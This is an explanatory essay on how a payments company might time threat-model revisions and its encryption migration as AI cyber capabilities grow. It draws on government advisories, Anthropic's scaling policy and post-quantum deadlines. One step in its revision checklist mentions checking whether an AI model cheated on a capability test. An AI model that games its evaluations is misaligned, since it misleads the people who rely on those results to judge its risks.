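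Critics of Version 3.0 objected mostly to what Anthropic would do after finding a danger. The earlier policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable, and the new one dropped that commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first of two posts with that main title, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and made future trust and coordination harder, though it thanks the company for admitting the change in advance. The second post, by thezvi, describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

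The same objection applies to schedules, because a deadline gives outsiders little assurance if the organisation can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic issued three updates to its policy in the first 29 months, then five new versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Several of these made only small clarifications, but the company changed both the off-cycle rules and the coverage date before publishing its second Risk Report.

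Anthropic itself decides whether a model is "significantly more capable", and its chief executive and responsible officer approve the Risk Report. The policy requires outside review only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model above a very high capability threshold and omits information readers would need to assess the risk. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will effectively be assessing its own work for now.

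Anthropic replies that fixed commitments can produce worse information. It says its thresholds were ambiguous, its tests went out of date, and it might have been unable to meet some of the later requirements without help from other companies and governments. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They first reacted rather negatively to the new version but came to see it more favourably, partly because it requires Anthropic to explain its decisions and report on some internal models. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than make commitments it won't keep.

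The reply is more convincing about how to respond than about when to review. An organisation may have good reason not to decide today what it will do about a capability nobody has seen yet, but it has much less reason to leave the date of its next review open. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was stricter about timing than the 2024 policy it replaced, because it required a published report at least every six months, whereas the 2024 policy required only "routine" preliminary assessments. However, Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's commitment about how it would respond.

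The critics' objection still applies to Anthropic's triggers because "significantly more capable" isn't defined by a number. The payments company can avoid this problem by using a published result as its trigger, as it did with AISI's cyber range. It can also require its board to approve any longer interval and record the reason before the old deadline passes. The team could still get more time for a difficult revision, but it couldn't change the rule after missing a deadline.

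## Carrying out a revision and testing the schedule

Once the calendar or a trigger has started a revision, the payments company needs a routine that ends in changed defences. After a capability step-up, the team can work in this order:

1. Check the evidence in the original test report, including whether the model cheated and who can use it.
2. Find the register entries that the step could make false, and any working habit that depends on attackers being slow.
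3. Recalculate the expected breaches for the routes that use those entries.
4. Decide which defences to add, speed up or drop.
5. Give each change one owner and one date.
6. Record what the team left alone, and why.

Teams are most likely to skip the fourth and sixth steps. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of security methods, warns that identifying threats without analysing defences gives "a list nobody can act on". Trail of Bits recommends recording how the team fixed each risk and why it chose that fix, or why it accepted the risk. Without that record, the next reviewer can't tell whether somebody examined the threat from disgruntled employees in April or forgot it.

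Trail of Bits suggests that its clients keep at least four parts of a threat model current: the zones with their own access rules, the connections between zones, the threat actors, and the assumptions that security depends on. It doesn't expect them to maintain everything. A better AI model changes the threat actors and assumptions but usually not the zones or connections, so a partial revision can take a week instead of a month.

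The consultancy also says a team can either build updates into its normal development tickets or put one person in charge of the updates. Tickets don't cover changes in attackers' tools, so the payments company needs a named person as well.

### When a partial revision is enough

A partial revision is enough when a step changes the numbers in the threat model but not its structure. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a similar approach in an automated tool for robot software that draws attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The tool has to run again from the beginning if someone reconfigures the robot's software, because data may then flow differently, but it can skip its first two steps if someone only updates a component.

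*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes responses ranging from adjusting existing settings, to adding a defence, to redesigning the system when basic assumptions of the threat model change substantially. Larger changes need more testing before they go live. If a partial revision suggests that a redesign may be needed, the payments company should stop and do a full revision.

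It should also do a full revision when two capability steps or 7.5 months have passed since the last one, after a major change to its own systems, or when an attack anywhere uses a route that its threat model doesn't include. Small errors build up between full revisions. If each partial revision has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a false assumption, the chance of having overlooked at least one is 36% after two partial revisions and 59% after four.

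### What AI tools can do

A manual threat modelling session typically takes several people from different teams 90 to 120 minutes, and most complex systems need more than one session. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *ThreatForest* as the benchmark for the tool they built at Amazon Web Services. The tool reads an application's source code, draws attack trees, matches each step to an ATT&CK entry and suggests defences.

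Across seven sample applications, a run of the tool took about nine minutes and cost $7.78 on average, and produced around 240 attack steps. A panel of AI raters scored its threats, attack trees and suggested defences between 0.63 and 0.68, where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. The raters found only 29% of its ATT&CK matches defensible. When Leo and colleagues asked the same AI model to do the whole job in one go, 63% of its matches were defensible, but it produced only 87 steps.

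The output still needs human review, which the nine minutes don't include. Checking 240 steps at two minutes each takes eight hours. A tool that produces fewer, better steps could easily save a small team more time.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used a stricter test, counting how many of the 63 known flaws in a mock banking application each tool's threats covered. Their own AI-assisted tool covered 46 from a diagram alone, and 58 when they gave it more documents and merged two runs. Microsoft's conventional tool covered 35. A list of known flaws is harder to dispute than a panel's opinion, but Adamov and colleagues didn't count irrelevant threats or measure how long anyone spent reading the results.

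A broader study by Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of human novices and experts. The tools did relatively poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts find. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study in which human analysts using STRIDE also tended to miss threats and were fairly slow.

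All three evaluations used AI models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Large companies are already using AI for this work. Shostack (2026), in *Appsec roundup*, points to an account by Amazon and the travel company TUI of AI-assisted threat modelling for more than 100 teams, though such wide adoption doesn't show how accurate the results are.

The bigger limitation for the payments company is that none of these tests measures whether a tool can correctly raise a success rate from 0.2 to 0.4 when attackers improve. They measure how well it finds threats in a description of a system. The company can use such a tool to look for routes its staff have missed, and leave the likelihoods to people who have read the test results. It should also check where the tool sends its data, since a threat model is a list of weaknesses. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing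 vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports a similar NCSC warning about sending source code and other sensitive information to outside AI providers.

If AI help halved the cost of a partial revision to $5,000, the square-root rule would shorten the best interval between partial revisions from 3.1 to 2.2 months.

### The April 2026 revision

Suppose the payments company already had its five-line register when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and that one of its triggers was "a restricted model completes a full cyber range". AISI's results set it off. The analyst confirms that the model finished the range and that Anthropic is limiting access to it, so criminals probably can't use it yet. If the warning period is four to seven months, they could have something similar between August and November.

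The team then goes through the register:

| Assumption | Verdict in April | Action |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 serious attempts a year | Still true, but likely to fail as tools spread | Plan for 100 and check the count every month |
| Three attempts in ten get in | Likely to fail, because it depends on monthly security fixes being fast enough | Fix serious flaws in exposed systems within three days |
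| One intruder in five reaches the payment system | False for the best restricted model, expected to fail for criminals from August | Add a second approval for large transfers |
| One in five of those gains transfer rights | Survives, since the range didn't test the company's own software | Ask hired testers to try again with an AI agent |
| Staff stop three bad transfers in four | Survives | Keep the planned drills |

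The second row assumes that attackers need more than a month to exploit a new flaw, a belief missing from the register. On 15 April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its warning about attacks that take hours rather than months, so the team had official evidence against that belief within weeks. The team adds the belief to the register as a sixth entry and marks it false.

Next, the team recalculates the theft route for when criminals catch up. It expects 100 attempts a year and guesses that slow fixes would let 40% of them in, instead of 30%. It also doubles the chance of reaching the payment system, to 0.4.

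| Defences | Calculation | Breaches a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Faster fixes | 100 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Second approval | 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.125 | 0.4 |
| Both | 100 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.125 | 0.3 |

If a breach costs $270,000, the two defences together save about $11,250 a month. The team chooses both and rejects the morning review of alarms, which would fail at this step. The head of IT is responsible for the fixes and the head of payments for the approval, both due by the end of June.

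Even with both defences, the company expects 0.3 breaches a year, twice the 0.15 it started with. It records this as a risk it accepts for now, and lists stricter separation between office computers and the payment system for its next full revision. It leaves the bank connections and cloud records alone because the test results don't change how they fit together.

Meeting a three-day deadline for every fix would be impossible. The UK's NCSC expects a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to Computer Weekly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA addressed the same problem in June by ordering federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and letting them defer low-risk ones (CISA, 2026). In some cases agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the fix, since the fix doesn't remove an attacker who already has access. The order doesn't bind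 private companies, but the agency "strongly encourages" them to do something similar, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*.

### Do faster attacks change the fundamentals?

Some commentators think that models like Mythos Preview require less rethinking than this. Goldfarb (2026), in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, argues that shielding a flaw until a fix is ready still depends on layered defences and well-built applications. Computer Weekly's *Mythos is turning up the heat on risk, not rewriting the rules* makes a similar case. New Zealand's cyber agency partly agrees. In June, its *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* (NCSC New Zealand, 2026) called effective security controls the best line of defence, but told organisations to review whether theirs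 were still fit for purpose.

Others say the old deadlines no longer work. CISA's Chris Butera told reporters that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" to patch systems that AI can exploit on a large scale, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*. Australia's cyber agency, the ASD, said it was "no longer safe" to assume that attackers will lag many months behind the best models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

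The two views are mostly compatible, and the ASD holds both, since it also advises organisations to strengthen the fundamentals. In the payments company's April revision, the second approval is an old idea that still works, but the monthly fixing cycle is now too slow. It was slow even by the earlier standard, a 14-day window that TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* compares with the new three-day limit.

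But the phrase "speed, not fundamentals" can mislead a team about a particular defence. Reviewing alarms is fundamental security work, yet a morning review is useless against an intruder who finishes overnight. For each defence, the team can ask whether it would still work if the attacker needed a tenth of the time. Requiring a second person to approve a transfer would still work, because the transfer waits for that person however fast the intruder is.

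The ASD's warning about the lag is harder to judge. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack, but Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to 12 months. SC Media UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports both views. It also reports Dennison's observation that the software around a model made more difference in Semgrep's tests than the choice of model. So attackers might gain a lot without waiting for a new release. The ASD's advice seems right for planning even if the lag sometimes turns out to be long.

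### Back-testing three schedules

A back-test checks how a rule would have performed on a past event. A yearly review is a realistic rule to start with. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) gives annual reviews as its example of a periodic check, on the grounds that threats evolve slowly. It also suggests an update when a prominent attack elsewhere uses a new method. Reviewing at every software release would be more frequent, but fewer than half of the companies that do threat modelling manage it, according to Security Compass' *The 2025 state of threat modeling and security by design*, a vendor's survey.

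For simplicity, we count the April step from 1 April. A full revision takes one month, a partial one takes a week, and the two defences take two months to install. The trigger starts a partial revision on 22 April, which allows three weeks for the test results to appear and for the analyst to check them.

| Schedule | Revision starts | Defences working | With 4 months' warning | With 7 months' warning |
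|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every January | 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 8 months late | 5 months late |
| Every January and July | 1 July 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 2 months late | 1 month early |
| Trigger | 22 April 2026 | End of June 2026 | 1 month early | 4 months early |

At $11,250 a month in extra expected losses, the yearly schedule costs the company about $56,000 to $90,000. The half-yearly schedule costs up to $22,500, and the trigger costs only the $10,000 revision. In a year with one such step, a company that reviews every January and adds a trigger would spend $70,000 on revisions, compared with $120,000 for two full revisions.

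The 7.5-month interval from the cost formula does only moderately well here. Starting from January, the next full revision would begin in mid-August and the defences would be working in mid-November, which is 3.5 months late with the short warning and half a month late with the long one. The interval works much better as a backup to a trigger than as the only schedule.

The real warning time was probably no more than seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model from November, roughly matched a closed model from June that was presumably at least as capable as Mythos Preview. The half-yearly schedule would then have been just in time, provided no criminals got an equally capable model sooner.

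This test covers only one event, and the result depends heavily on the event's date. A step in late December would have come just before a revision on both schedules, while one in early February would have come 11 months before the next yearly revision and five months before the next half-yearly one. If a step is equally likely to come at any time of year, four months of warning is enough to have defences ready in time in 8% of cases on the yearly schedule and 17% on the half-yearly one. With seven months of warning, the figures are 33% and 67%.

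The April case made the trigger look better than it is, because the step was hard to miss. Besides Singapore's advisory, NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) came out on 23 April, so an analyst who overlooked AISI's report would soon have heard the news from a government. The improvement between two versions of Mythos Preview got no such announcement. Anyone who writes a trigger after the event will also naturally choose one that would have worked.

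The company can run a fairer test from now on, because the triggers will be fixed before the events. For every step it learns about, it can log when the news appeared, when each schedule would have prompted a revision, and when criminals seem to have caught up. If steps come every three months, it will have six cases in a year and a half, which is still a small sample.

### Signs that a schedule is failing

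The company can find out that its schedule is wrong without waiting for a breach. One early sign is a run of revisions that change no defence. An occasional revision like this is normal, but if AI capabilities rise one step every six months, two in a row should happen only about 6% of the time on the best fixed schedule. If that happens, the team should check whether it is revising too often or failing to act on what it finds.

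Failing to act on threat models seems to be common. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations and found that follow-up was mostly ad hoc and usually left to the development team. Hired testers often found the same unresolved problems later. In a survey described in Threat Modeling Connect's *State of Threat Modeling Report*, 52% of respondents did not report regularly to management. The payments company can require every revision to end with a decision on each affected entry, even if the decision is to do nothing, and send its board a one-page list of those decisions.

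Repeated surprises suggest that the interval is too long or the team is watching the wrong sources. If the team gave ten assumptions an 80% chance each of lasting the year, and they failed independently, five or more would fail by chance only about 3% of the time. But one step can break several assumptions at once, so the team should count the separate events that surprised it as well as the failed assumptions. It could also invite incident responders to its threat modelling sessions. Two people Verreydt and colleagues interviewed thought responders were particularly useful in these sessions, but the responders rarely had time to attend.

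A trigger can go off on time and still fail if nobody responds. The analyst may dismiss most alarms for good reasons, so the company should look for alarms with no recorded decision by the deadline. The usual remedy is to name a deputy and approve the $10,000 for a partial revision in advance. If nobody would act on a trigger even when the alarm was real, the company should delete it. Stricter paperwork could make things worse, since one of the Dutch interviewees said that under compliance requirements people "will just not write stuff down anymore". A one-line record of each alarm is probably enough.

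Finally, a review may start before the team has finished the work from the last one. Some overlap is unavoidable because the company re-examines its most dangerous assumptions every seven or eight weeks and a new defence takes two months to install. The warning sign is a growing number of overdue actions. If each review creates four actions and the team completes three before the next, it will be six or seven behind after a year. Many organisations are falling behind in a similar way. Tenable, a security vendor, cites Verizon figures showing that the share of vulnerabilities fully fixed fell in 2025 from 38% the year before. The payments company should start each review with the overdue list. If the list has grown twice in a row, the company should use the next review's budget to finish the work, unless a new step in AI capabilities threatens a ruinous loss.

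## Planning for defences that take longer to build than the warning time

The payments company can install a second approval in two months, so a good trigger gives it a fair chance of finishing before criminals catch up. Other defences take much longer. Suppose the company wants to replace the encryption throughout its payment network, which will take two years.

Even with seven months of warning, the longest acceptable wait before a revision is now 7 − 1 − 24 = −18 months. The company would have to start 18 months before anyone saw the new capability, or 21 months before with only four months of warning.

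Revising more often hardly helps. The table assumes four months of warning and a capability that appears at a random point between revisions.

| Full revision every | Cost of revisions a year | Average delay before the defence works |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $60,000 | 27 months |
| 3 months | $240,000 | 22.5 months |
| 1 month | $720,000 | 21.5 months |

Going from yearly to monthly revisions costs $660,000 a year and saves 5.5 months. No schedule can bring the delay below 21 months.

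The company shouldn't count on a longer warning either. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a Five Eyes intelligence statement about AI-powered attacks: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in an August open letter that organisations had only months to prepare.

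A defence that takes two years to build therefore has to withstand the attackers it will face once it is finished. If the length of the tasks that attackers' tools can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will double just over five times during the 25 months of revision and building, a roughly 40-fold increase. The company's threat model covers only one and two steps ahead. Cryptographers have tried for decades to choose defences that far in advance, and some of what AI models did in 2026 surprised them.

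### Choosing key lengths by steady growth

An encryption key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a designer can prepare for faster computers by choosing a longer key. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) works out how long a key has to be to stay safe until a given year.

They started from DES, an old US encryption standard with 56-bit keys, and assumed that it was strong enough for business use until 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, which adds two-thirds of a bit a year, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, which adds another tenth. For ciphers like DES:

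bits needed in year y = 56 + 0.77 × (y − 1982)

This gives about 90 bits for 2026. A 128-bit key, a common length today, should last into the 2070s.

The recommended key lengths for RSA, a widely used method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, were also based on the assumption that attack methods improve at a steady rate, which made the keys even longer. This approach works well against gradual progress because extra bits are much easier to add during a system's design than afterwards.

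But the formula does not account for sudden discoveries. A large quantum computer would break RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, by a different method that longer keys do little to stop. Better mathematics can have a similar effect without new hardware. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

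Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world is already replacing its old algorithms and can test the new ones before it depends on them. That is more reassuring about HAWK, which nobody has to replace, than about the methods that protect payments now.

### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for when to start replacing encryption. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until somebody can break the current encryption. An organisation should act now if:

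x + y > z

The x matters because an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once the encryption is broken. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes adversaries are already doing this, according to its release in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

Suppose the payments company's account data must stay secret for five years and the migration takes two, so x + y = 7. In January 2027 the company considers three possible break dates:

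| Encryption breaks in January | z | Latest start | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 years | January 2023 | Start at once, already four years late |
| 2035 | 8 years | January 2028 | Start within a year |
| 2045 | 18 years | January 2038 | It can wait 11 years |

Even if work starts immediately, the new encryption would not be working until January 2029. If the break comes in 2030, an attacker could then read sensitive data recorded from 2025 to 2028. Nothing can protect the data already recorded in 2025 and 2026, but every month of delay would expose another month's data.

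A point forecast of 2035 would show only that the company has a year to spare. The scenarios also show that a break five years earlier would be damaging, while a later one would make an early start only somewhat wasteful.

The company can also reduce x. If it replaced customers' account numbers every three years, it could start as late as 2030 and still be ready for a break in 2035.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, usually need to stay secure for less time. A criminal who learns to forge signatures in 2030 can't use them to send a payment in 2027. Signatures on live payment orders need to last for roughly no time after the payment, so even if they can be forged in 2030, the company has until January 2028 to start replacing them. Signatures on contracts or long-lived equipment need to stay secure for longer.

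### The official migration dates

Post-quantum cryptography uses mathematics that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. In May 2022, a US presidential memorandum ordered sensitive federal systems to adopt it by 2035, as the law firm Skadden (2026) recounts. An executive order in June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), set earlier deadlines for the most important systems. In October NIST completed its own plan, written by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. These are the US dates as they stood in early December 2026:

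| Date | Requirement | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | New purchases use quantum-resistant algorithms | National security systems |
| By the end of 2030 | Post-quantum key establishment (agreeing on a shared secret key) | Federal high-value and high-impact systems |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size | Users of NIST standards |
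| By the end of 2031 | Post-quantum digital signatures | Federal high-value and high-impact systems |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows quantum-vulnerable public-key methods | Users of NIST standards |

The first date comes from Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The NIST dates come from Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). "Deprecated" means an organisation may still use a method but accepts some risk by doing so.

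The June order covers only high-value and high-impact systems, though Otto describes it as moving the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. It gives those systems an extra year for signatures. Mosca's x may explain the extra year, though the order doesn't give a reason. The order also calls for a rule that would bind certain federal contractors from the end of 2030.

None of these dates binds the payments company directly, but they still matter to it because an organisation often can't upgrade until its vendors do, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*. Pogorelec also reports NIST's observation that past cryptographic transitions took ten to 20 years. If the company needed five years rather than the two it estimated, it would have had to start in January 2025 to be ready for a break in 2035.

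### What the December 2026 joint statement changes

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, which referred to the discoveries on 2 December.

The statement changes no official dates, but it is a good reason to treat them as outer limits. Before it, most plans treated z as the time until a large quantum computer exists. Now z also depends on how soon someone else finds the same weaknesses and turns them into a practical attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the deadline for migrating their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier.

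The official dates may also move soon. On 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transitions, starting with high-risk and critical systems. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST also said it would soon publish a more aggressive timeline for retiring the old methods.

The statement doesn't mean that criminals can read encrypted payments today. Anthropic and OpenAI say the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public, and three US government cyber bodies (ONCD, NSA and CISA) saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly.

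The statement also does not identify the affected algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance tells operators of sensitive government networks to remove several methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from such details that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than people thought. Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier, another security expert, heard something similar from a source. This is still guesswork, but if they are right, the steady-growth method would have failed badly, because cryptographers usually rate those curves as about equal to a 128-bit key.

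Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The payments company therefore can't tell how much of its warning time has passed. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from hacking tests, so it may not apply to new mathematics.

The replacement methods seem sound for now. Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind two of those standards. Otto reports that Anthropic found no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST assessed the research and remains confident in its standards. Even so, a company that spends two years installing new encryption should make sure it can replace the new method faster than it replaced the old one.

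### Adaptive pathways

Mosca's inequality gives a starting date for one migration, but it doesn't cover what to do if the new method fails too. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed a way to plan a sequence of measures in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, using water management in the Rhine Delta as their example.

Planners first list their options and work out the conditions under which each would stop meeting its goal. For a flood barrier, the condition might be a certain rise in sea level. They then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions could arrive. The sea might reach that level by 2050 if it rises fast, or by 2090 if it rises slowly. Finally, they map the possible sequences of options, choose a preferred route, and decide which signs would lead them to switch to another.

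The payments company could make a small version for its encryption:

| Option | Stops working when | Time to put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current encryption and replace account numbers more often | Somebody can break it at a practical cost | 3 months |
| Combine the old method with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker must break both | Somebody can break both | 24 months |
| Change to a post-quantum method based on different mathematics | Somebody can break that too | 6 months if the system allows easy replacement, 24 if it doesn't |

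The latest date to start switching is the date the current option could stop working, minus the time needed to put the next one in place. For sensitive data, the company also subtracts the number of years the data must stay secret. If it expected both parts of the combined method to fail in January 2040, it would have to start replacing the method by July 2034 if its system made replacement easy, or by January 2033 if not.

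Security specialists use the term *crypto-agility* for knowing where an organisation uses cryptography and being able to replace it easily, without disrupting the business. This shortens the response time, so it helps even when nobody can predict which method will fail next. According to Otto, the NSA's advisory stressed replaceability as much as strength, because systems bought today may rely on the same cryptography for years.

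The approach depends on somebody noticing the condition before the latest switching date. Sea level rises slowly and in public, but a mathematical discovery can make a safe option useless in a day, and the discoverer may keep it secret. The payments company should therefore treat the first option as temporary and begin the second before there is any sign of such a discovery.

### Robust decision making

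*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND report by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), describes a different approach called *robust decision making*. Analysts start with a proposed plan and use a computer to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They look for the conditions that make the plan fail, then change the plan and test it again. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

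One common measure is *regret*, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future. Suppose the payments company's migration costs $2 million if the company starts in January 2027, $1.5 million if it starts in January 2029, after vendors have done more of the work, and $1 million if it waits until the break. Suppose also that each year of data an attacker can read costs the company $1 million. The table shows total costs in millions of dollars, leaving out data from before 2027, which no plan can protect.

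| Plan | Break in 2030 | Break in 2035 | Break in 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in January 2027 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Start in January 2029 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Start when the break comes | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

Starting now is at most $500,000 worse than the best plan in any of the three futures. Waiting for the break is the worst plan in all three, even though its migration is the cheapest. Judged by the largest shortfall from the best plan, starting now remains the best choice unless it costs over $1 million more than starting in 2029.

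A real analysis would also vary the length of the migration, the loss per year and the chance that the new method fails. It might show, for example, that starting in 2029 does badly mainly when the break comes before 2036, so the company would know to investigate how likely that is.

Robust decision making is better for finding where a plan fails, while adaptive pathways are better for planning what to do next and when. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) applied both to the same hypothetical river and concluded that the methods complement each other. They also found that robust decision making gives analysts little guidance on many of the choices they have to make. The payments company probably needs only a spreadsheet of three plans and perhaps a dozen futures, then a short list of options and switching dates.

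### Is it too early to prepare?

Money spent preparing for a distant break can't be spent on defences against theft this year. Starting the migration in 2027 instead of 2029 would cost an extra $500,000, which would pay for eight full revisions of the threat model.

The best start date also depends on how likely each break date is, which the regret table doesn't show. If the company gives the 2030 break a 10% chance, the 2035 break 30% and the 2045 break 60%, starting in 2027 and starting in 2029 both cost $2.2 million on average. A manager who thinks the 2030 break is less likely than that could reasonably wait. If the December announcements raise the chance of the 2030 break to 20% and lower that of the 2045 break to 50%, starting now saves $200,000 on average compared with waiting.

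Sarma and colleagues discuss the same dispute in government preparation for advanced AI. The argument for preparing early is that being caught unprepared is usually worse than preparing too soon. They warn that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending, because somebody can always point to a worse catastrophe. The harm from excessive caution is also easy to overlook, since nobody can count the useful projects that never started.

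In reply, they suggest looking first for investments that would be useful in every scenario, such as technical expertise and systems for tracking AI capabilities. They would separate these from measures that make sense only if change comes soon, and openly state the assumptions behind those measures. For security, though, they advise planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

This reply settles only part of the dispute. An investment can be useful in every scenario and still be less useful than something else the company could buy. And a full migration isn't useful in every scenario, since starting in 2027 wastes $500,000 if the break comes in 2045.

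Even a manager who expects the company's encryption to be broken in 2045 has good reason to do parts of the migration now. Suppose the full migration takes 24 months, including six months and $50,000 to list every place where the company uses encryption. Making the list now cuts the remaining response time to 18 months, whenever the break comes, and helps staff find old software that already needs security fixes. Requiring replaceable encryption in new contracts costs little, while fixing a system that lacks it could take years.

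How fast to carry out the rest of the migration is a separate decision from when to start. The NSA says that delay increases costs, while Soghoian argues that a rushed migration costs far more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Both can be right, because a company that starts late is more likely to have to rush. Otto reports that Richard Horne, head of the UK's NCSC, advised organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

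The payments company handles sensitive data and other people's money, so it belongs in the first group. It should start the list and change its contracts now, then migrate the connections that carry long-lived account data, and then payment signatures. Office systems that hold little confidential data can wait for their normal replacement dates.
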